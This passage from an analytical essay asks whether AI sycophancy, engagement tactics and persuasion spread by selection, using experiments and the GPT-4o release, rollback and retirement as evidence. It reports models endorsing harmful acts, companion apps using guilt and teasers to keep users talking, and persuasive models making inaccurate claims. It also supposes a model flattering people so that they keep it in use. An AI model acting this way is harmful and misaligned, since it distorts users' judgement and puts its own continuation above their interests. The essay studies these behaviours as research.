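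These models still relied on outside help. A protected computing environment ran the programs and prompted the models, and Hintze compares it to the cell that a virus uses. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the mutations in the rest were all fatal. Hintze then added text that the program ignored, and a mutation in that text was harmless. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

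Hintze then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Every model had the same amount of computation, so those that copied themselves accurately and used less of it per copy left more working offspring. In 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent, mainly because of two mutations. In other lineages, text that didn't affect reproduction slowly decayed. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start and 84 after 300 steps.

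Another experiment used the weights as the genome. The model produced a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but 12 of the 100 stopped mutating. Nearly all their surviving models had made the same small change to the program, which made the computer skip the instruction that altered the weights. Their offspring were safe from harmful mutations but could no longer improve. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and that this may limit its evolution.

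Firms already copy weights exactly, but commercial models don't get stuck in the same way, because people keep making new variants by training the copies further. The firm sets the mutation rate and aims the mutations at what it wants, which is one reason to compare AI development to domestication. Hintze suggests that models might one day copy their own weights and fine-tune the copies, but didn't test this.

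Reproduction by teaching was much less accurate. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, teach a new model that started from random weights and learned from the parent's outputs. After training on two billion words and word fragments, the offspring could copy the genome almost perfectly, but on tests of knowledge and ability it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. A successor that learns from an older model's outputs can therefore inherit some traits nearly intact and lose much of the rest.

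### Weights, recipes and personas

Weights meet the first condition most clearly. Variants differ in how sycophantic they are, and exact copies keep that trait in full, while fine-tuned models often keep much of it. Copying all of a model's traits together doesn't disqualify the weights, because Dawkins treated the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single replicator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

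Training recipes can also pass on sycophancy, even to a model with different weights. Tülu 3's original preference training had slightly reduced its sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, as in OLMo 3's recipe, Tülu 3 became more than twice as sycophantic as it had been before preference training. A firm could therefore discard a model's weights, start from a new base model, and get a similarly sycophantic model by reusing the recipe. But changing the models that supply the answers can reverse the recipe's effect, so whether the new model inherits the trait depends on which parts of the recipe the firm keeps.

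The evidence is weakest for personas. The text that calls up a persona is easy to copy exactly, and users do share it. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* counts memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, as less typical scaffolded reproducers, and a persona would fit there too. But the same text may produce different behavior in different models, and even in a single model, a trait can depend on the surrounding text. In work by Vo and colleagues, tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training, although the models' internal activity still showed traces of the trait. To test heredity in personas, researchers could give the same persona text to several models and measure how much each one flatters users.

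## Whether flattery, engagement and persuasion make people choose and keep a model

Models can inherit flattery from earlier models, but inheritance alone doesn't make a trait spread. The second and third conditions for host manipulation are that the trait changes what people do and that this leads to more copies. The second can hold without the third, because a user may open a chatbot every day without affecting which model the firm releases next. A user may also enjoy a chatbot and never open it again. Most experiments have measured how much people like a chatbot. Fewer have looked at whether they would go back to it, and hardly any have examined whether this leads to more copies.

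### Flattery in personal advice

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what their users do. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral whose weights anyone could download. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. Another AI model judged whether each response endorsed the user's action.

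The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases. They endorsed the harmful or dishonest acts, which included pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, in 47 percent of the responses that took a clear position. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models' average was 48 percent higher, which seems to mean percentage points. The paper's overall figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, is close to the average of 51, 47 and 48.

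Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after publicly registering their analysis plans. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the forum had sided against them, and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot's sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models did.

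After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being right were 43 and 62 percent higher and willingness to make repairs was 21 and 28 percent lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a supportive one.

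Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9 percent more, and were about 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They often described it as objective or fair, so apparently many didn't notice the flattery. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

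The study is limited evidence about copying because the researchers asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. They also compared flattery with criticism rather than with neutral replies, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of criticism, in which case a polite chatbot that took no side might appeal to people just as much.

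In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

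The neutral chatbot in this experiment was quite unlike a normal product. The underlying model, GPT-4o, produced so much validating language that the researchers had a second model remove it from the chatbot's answers. The comparison is therefore a good test of flattery, but a firm choosing between two candidates for release would probably see a smaller difference between them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three chatbots, or none, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

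About 16 percent of the people assigned to a chatbot didn't complete all 12 conversations, and this share didn't clearly differ between the three chatbots. The experiment therefore gives no sign that flattery kept more people coming back. But it is a weak test, because participants received a bonus for finishing and had no other chatbot to switch to.

### How much flattery people want

The main contrary evidence comes from an experiment in which people's choice of chatbot had consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for most decisions, talked to a chatbot before choosing. With an ordinary version of the chatbot, 62 percent of the arguments it gave supported the participant's leaning.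 Instructing the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning raised this to 77 percent.

After each conversation, participants chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of these choices. They chose the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often and rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. The difference in choices could be chance, but the experiment was large and does not support the idea that more flattery always wins more users. Participants cared more about which model they had, choosing GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o by a margin of 5.6 points.

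These results are compatible with those of Cheng and of Ibrahim. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already flattered its users, so their experiment shows only that people don't want more flattery than they usually get, not that they would be happy with less. The topic probably matters too, since someone who has just quarreled with a friend has more use for comfort than someone forecasting a company's earnings.

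People also seem to like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People were more inclined to use a chatbot the more excited they found it (correlations of about 0.3) and less inclined the more obsequious they found it (about −0.2). Uncritical agreement made little difference. If firms select for what users enjoy, we might expect enthusiastic chatbots more than obsequious ones.

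Conlon and Schwardmann's results also complicate the evidence of harm. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with having no chatbot. It seems to have supplied useful information along with its flattery. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction. In a survey, 82 percent of 249 researchers had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push such people further apart. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI advice, so their experiments show that a flattering adviser is worse than a critical one, but not that it is worse than no adviser.

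Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model was sycophantic by their measure, giving more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There has been no clear trend since 2024, as the estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year is indistinguishable from zero.

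If people always rewarded more flattery and firms always responded by providing it, we would expect flattery to rise. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that firms may already provide about as much as users like. Biologists would call this stabilizing selection, in which a middle value does better than either extreme. Flattery would then stay level, but it would also stay level if users' preferences had no influence, or if firms' efforts to reduce sycophancy roughly canceled out the rewards for it. OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, launched in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues report that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the test that uses requests for personal advice.

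### Keeping users in the conversation

Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, have a more direct way to hold attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular ones respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Two people classified the replies. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo, and others expressed hurt or role-played holding the user back.

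Such replies made up 59 percent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them, and the widely reported average of 37 percent excludes it. Apps of the same general kind can therefore differ widely in this trait.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six prepared replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. Participants who got a neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted to tell them one more thing before they went stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a plea that the chatbot existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.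 In a second experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Questionnaire answers suggested that the participants who stayed did so out of curiosity and anger, and they weren't enjoying themselves more than the others. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying out of politeness.

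A manipulative farewell may also hold users' attention briefly and then lose them. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of these farewells from an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to quit was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy plea, and 74 after a message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, about the same as after the neutral reply. A firm that judged farewells by the length of the conversation would favor all of the manipulative replies, but one that judged them by whether users stayed with the app would probably keep the promise of one more thing and drop the needy plea.

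Even the most effective reply to a goodbye would add little to the total time people spend on an app. Users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' three data sets. If every goodbye led to an extra 82 seconds, as it did when the reply promised one more thing, the average conversation would last about 10 to 19 seconds longer. The extra time would affect later models only if the firm favored the variant because of it.

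### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied engagement over a longer period. They adjusted the internal activity of one Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", meaning that the model joked, claimed to have feelings, told personal stories and showed an interest in the user. This method let them vary the strength of the trait in small steps. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

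After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. They rated the two equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, however, increased. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also finished with a stronger wish for future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also find in addiction. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on users' emotional or social health.

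The friendliest version was less appealing than the moderately friendly one, much as Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery didn't help. But Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models from 2023 to 2025 and found that friendliness rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. They estimated that the typical 2025 model was still somewhat below the level of friendliness that people found most appealing.

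A firm that compares variants after single conversations would overestimate how much users will like the friendlier one a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on such short-term ratings. If so, the way firms measure approval could favor a trait even when its appeal doesn't last.

These participants, too, had agreed to come back every day, so the study couldn't show whether friendliness brings people back. They had one free choice at the end, to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. A moderately friendly version got the most goodbyes, but the friendly versions as a group didn't get clearly more than the cold ones.

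Other studies link heavier use to stronger attachment, though cause and effect are less certain. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports that attachment to AI rose 33 percentage points more in a group of active users than in a comparison group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

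### Persuasion

Chatbots can change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. People who talked with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o agreed with its position by an average of 11.8 points more than people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up one month after earlier conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of their effect remained.

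The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, true or not. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. Models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions about three points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

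Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that persuasiveness increases when someone selects for it. They trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the researchers sent the one that the trained model rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points. The researchers chose the goal, and the procedure selected among replies rather than among models.

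No one appears to have tested whether a model's persuasiveness affects its adoption. The experiments measured political opinions, not whether participants wanted to use the model again or whether persuasive models gained more customers. OpenAI did release the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, but there is no evidence that it did so for that reason.

People may find these conversations engaging. Participants had to exchange only two messages with the chatbot to be paid, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain a demanding political discussion outside a paid survey. An experiment could test persuasion's effect on adoption more directly by having chatbots of different persuasive ability respond to customers who want to cancel their subscriptions.

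### Ratings, leaderboards and what firms release

In an early analysis of human ratings of the kind used in preference training, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones. Often the two answers were equally validating, and the largest differences often came in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

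A rater who prefers an answer that says "you're right" may be correct, which weakens the case that raters reward sycophancy. A small preference for flattery could still have a large effect if a firm repeatedly trained its models on that preference, but these data don't show whether that happens.

Evidence from public leaderboards is closer to the market. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, adjusted the rankings for the length and formatting of answers. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added *sentiment control*, which also adjusts for emotional tone and emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

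So voters reward presentation as well as substance. An answer can be long, cheerful and full of emoji without praising anyone, so this isn't quite the same as rewarding flattery. Arena also adjusted for several features at once, which makes it hard to tell how much tone mattered by itself.

Llama 4 shows why winning approval doesn't always produce copies. In April 2025 an experimental version ranked second, behind a Gemini model, on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The site's operators described this version as customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. People therefore downloaded a plainer version than the one that had earned the high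 ranking.

Leaderboards may have more influence before a model's release than after it. The Decoder reports on a dispute over companies that tested models privately on a leaderboard site, whose operators defended the practice as a legitimate way to find out which variant suits users best. If a company tests several variants this way and releases the favorite, users' approval leads directly to that variant being copied, much as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

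Researchers have found that people prefer flattery in personal advice and say they are willing to return to a model that offers it. It is still mostly an assumption that people actually return more often, and that firms keep or release a model for this reason. Experiments on engagement have measured extra minutes of use and growing attachment, but not whether users keep an app longer. A firm could test both traits by randomly assigning customers to different variants for several months, recording who stays, and publishing how the results affected its next release.

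The experiments also leave out business customers. A company that wants a model to sort invoices or check code has little use for praise, and presumably compares accuracy, speed and price. If it chose a flattering model for those reasons, the flattery would spread only as a by-product.

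## GPT-4o: how users' approval affected its release, withdrawal and return

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), only the original ChatGPT model may have been the default for longer. OpenAI released and withdrew one very flattering version of GPT-4o, later removed the model entirely, and brought it back when users protested. OpenAI and reporters have described these decisions in unusual detail, which makes it possible to trace how a trait of the model affected decisions about copying it.

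OpenAI has released several variants under the name "GPT-4o". Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2024 update that users tended to prefer, according to the company's experiments and the feedback it received. OpenAI said it would have liked to explain exactly how the new answers differed, but was still working out how to measure such differences. The update shows that a firm can select a variant for its popularity without knowing which trait made it popular, though nothing suggests that this variant was more flattering.

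### The variant called HH

For the April 2025 update, engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company first narrowed the candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then gave these to some of its users in A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one variant, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

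The published experiments on flattery don't provide this kind of evidence about whether users actually came back. OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings and side-by-side choices. But nobody has published the size of the difference in return visits, and some users may have come back for HH's other changes, such as how it used memory.

OpenAI attributes HH's flattery to its training, which took place before any user had compared the variants. It says the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 7.2. If they count for 30 percent,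 the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 7.1, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI saw the problem before the release. The company wrote that its testers had doubts but hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, favorable user tests were the deciding factor in the release. Users' approval outweighed a known objection to flattery if the employees are right, but only a vague unease if OpenAI's version is right.

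### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that it gave them unearned praise. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been the default for less than five days.

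It's not clear why a variant that did well in tests did badly after release. The people who complained may not have been typical, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. People may also tire of flattery, which would fit the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which people gradually found a friendly chatbot less engaging. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

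The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. This resembles what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a version of a gene spreads because it sits close to another that selection favors. OpenAI's release notes list no further change to GPT-4o's personality before August, so ChatGPT's users probably kept getting GG's flattery for about another 100 days.

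The rollback still selected against flattery, and OpenAI took steps to do so again. Its published rules for models already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no test for sycophancy that a new variant had to pass before release. OpenAI said it would add one, and would block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B test results were good. These changes might have kept HH from reaching the public.

### Removal and return in August 2025

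OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. One aim of the removal was to spare users from having to pick a model, and GPT-4o's flattery doesn't seem to have been the reason. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes showing that OpenAI retired seven other models at the same time, including several that specialized in reasoning.

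Users protested within hours. On August 8 Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and wrote that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it." By August 12 all paying users could select it again. OpenAI gave users' feedback as its reason, which makes this the most direct link in the case between users' attachment and a decision to keep running a model.

The users who won this concession were a small share of the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the decision to "a subset of Plus and Pro users." A trait can apparently keep a model in service if a few paying customers care about it a great deal, even if most people are indifferent to it or dislike it. Altman seemed to have this in mind when he promised, as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025), to make GPT-5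 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o."

Some of the anger was also about GPT-5's performance. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the system that directed questions to the right version of GPT-5 had broken on launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

### Retirement and the campaign to keep the model

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was doing so because newer models now had the qualities users had missed and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in late 2025. If the percentage refers to a group of that size, about 800,000 people a day were still choosing the model.

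The figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who had the choice. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a petition that made this objection. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and paying users often had to switch back to it by hand because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. GPT-4o's earlier success was also an imperfect measure of users' preference. Willison notes that many people had used it simply because it was the default.

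GPT-4o's retirement is also weak evidence that OpenAI selected against flattery, because the company retires nearly all its models. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day as the main versions of GPT-5, the less validating successor. GPT-5 had been available there for about six months and GPT-4o for about 21.

This time the protests failed. A petition to keep GPT-4o, begun in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on February 28. Campaigners asked for less as the model became harder to get. They first wanted it back in ChatGPT, then wanted OpenAI to publish its weights. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked the company to at least promise not to delete the weights. QbitAI reports that OpenAI has not responded.

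### What users were defending

The campaigners rarely described what they missed as flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their chatbot and felt that its character couldn't survive in another model. Others had built GPT-4o into their creative work and found GPT-5 less imaginative.

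Lai also found that many people objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7 versus 14.9 percent), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. People who protested because OpenAI took GPT-4o away without asking them were not necessarily defending any of its traits.

Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its accuracy only for the reasons, on just 200 posts. Both studies used posts with the campaign's hashtag,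 so they describe committed supporters rather than GPT-4o's users in general.

Neither study separates warmth from sycophancy, which is hard to do in practice. People who value a chatbot because it never judges them may mean that it is kind, or that it gives the unconditional validation that the ELEPHANT test counts as sycophantic. Researchers could test which of these users value by offering them a version of GPT-4o that kept its tone but disagreed with them when they were wrong. OpenAI did something a little like this when it gave later models a friendlier manner, and use of GPT-4o had fallen to 0.1 percent by the time the company retired it. But OpenAI had also changed the default model, so the fall doesn't show that warmth was all people wanted.

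### Longer survival or reproduction

The restoration in August 2025 produced no new variant. OpenAI kept running the existing weights for about six more months, for paying users only. GPT-4o therefore survived, with however many extra running copies those users required. It would have reproduced if developers had made new models from it, as they could if OpenAI published the weights. The July coalition asked for the March 2025 version, apparently GG, which was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. Few campaigners seem to have had reproduction in mind, however. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, only 3.5 percent asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

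After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model remained available in the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also removed the variant that people had campaigned for from the API. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the API's version of the current ChatGPT model on February 17, 2026, and the newest remaining GPT-4o variant dated from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API entirely in January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned copies may not remain available any longer than that, since OpenAI generally shuts these down on the same schedule as the model they came from.

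A firm can also preserve a model's weights regardless of the model's popularity. QbitAI notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Like a dormant seed, a stored file that nobody runs has survived, but it has no effect on users and no descendants unless someone uses it again.

GPT-4o may have had more influence on later models through its users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with people, and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2," which had improved personalities and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. On this account, the warmth returned because people had asked for it. Engineers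 could have produced it without using GPT-4o's weights or answers, much as a breeder can produce long hair in a new line of dogs after the old line has died out.

OpenAI also kept removing behavior of this kind. In October 2025 it added a section to its rules that discourages language likely to make users emotionally reliant on a model. In March 2026 it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as telling users they would never believe what came next. In the experiments on companion apps, a similar promise of one more thing kept people talking. OpenAI therefore moved later models toward warmth and away from some ways of holding attention, but ordinary sycophancy persisted in GPT-5 and later models, according to the studies by Ye and by Conlon and Schwardmann.

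### The case and the five conditions

GPT-4o's variants differed in how much they flattered users, and copying their weights preserved these differences, so individual variants meet the first condition. It is much less certain that GPT-5 and its successors inherited anything from them. The second condition also seems to be met. Users rated HH more highly and returned to it more often, and some later petitioned for GPT-4o or canceled their subscriptions. It is unclear how much of this was due to flattery, because users always responded to a whole model rather than to a single trait.

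The evidence is mixed on the third condition, that the trait leads to more copies. Users' approval helped get HH released to hundreds of millions of people, and their attachment to GPT-4o kept it available for six more months. But HH's flattery also led to its withdrawal within days, and a slightly less flattering HH might have stayed in service until August. This kind of selection favors variants that please users without being so obsequious that people notice and complain. A parasite would face a similar limit if its host could notice its effects and remove it.

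The fourth condition requires that GPT-4o flattered people because flattery had led to more copies. HH meets this condition only partly, because user ratings helped produce its flattery through training rather than through the copying of flattering ancestors. GG's flattery persisted after the rollback because OpenAI wanted GG's other abilities.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Some users came to serious harm, but without a comparison group we can't tell how often flattery was responsible. Many of GPT-4o's defenders said that it had comforted them or helped them through depression, but their accounts also lack a comparison group. OpenAI's interests also conflicted, because the versions that increased daily use brought it public embarrassment and lawsuits.

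## Whether these traits exist because they increase copying

A trait meets the fourth condition for host manipulation only if it arose, or has stayed common, because people made more copies of the models that had it. OpenAI released one flattering variant of GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people because users approved of it, but the flattery came from training.

### Four ways a model could come to flatter

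Preference training can teach a model to flatter people by adjusting its weights toward answers that people rate highly. Like the first stage of training, on ordinary text, this adjusts a single model and doesn't require competition between models. Several open models already had most of their sycophancy before preference training, so some of it may come from imitating polite and agreeable writing.

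Developers may also make several finished variants of a model and keep the one that flatters most, so flattery affects which variant they copy. A market can have the same effect on a larger scale. If customers leave one firm's chatbot for a more flattering rival, the rival's maker runs more copies of it and has more reason to build the next model on it, while the first firm may retire its own.

Finally, a model might flatter people because it reasons that they will then keep it in use. This would be manipulation in the everyday sense, done to achieve a goal, and it could happen even if nobody had ever copied a flattering model.

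Only choice among variants and competition between products select among things that people copy, so only they can make flattery an adaptation like a cuckoo chick's call. Training may supply the flattery that a release decision then spreads, much as mutation supplies variation to natural selection. The strong reading therefore doesn't fail just because training came first. But mutations are random with respect to what would be useful, whereas training on ratings pushes every variant toward whatever raters like. Flattery could therefore become universal even if firms chose at random which variants to release.

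Markets can also spread a trait without spreading the model that had it. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow ideas from their competitors, and that natural selection weakens as this borrowing mixes lineages. If a firm trains its model to sound like a rival's popular, cheerful chatbot, cheerfulness becomes more common because customers like it, but the rival's model gains no descendants.

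### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary genetics, published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a trait from everything else that changes the trait between generations. The trait can be anything. According to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), researchers have used the equation to study cooperation, ecology and even the selection of loops of music. It reads:

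Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in each parent, and z̄ is the average over all parents. Δz̄ is the change in this average from one generation to the next. The number of descendants a parent leaves is w, and its average over all parents is w̄. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its descendants.

The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term measures transmission, meaning how descendants differ from their parents. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with more descendants.

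Suppose a firm has three variants with flattery scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that leave one, two and three descendants respectively. The average score is 0.5 and the average number of descendants is 2. The covariance is the average of each variant's score times its number of descendants, minus the product of the two averages: (0.2 + 1.0 + 2.4)/3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. Dividing this by the average number of descendants gives a selection term of 0.1. If descendants flatter exactly as much as their parents did, the transmission term is zero and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

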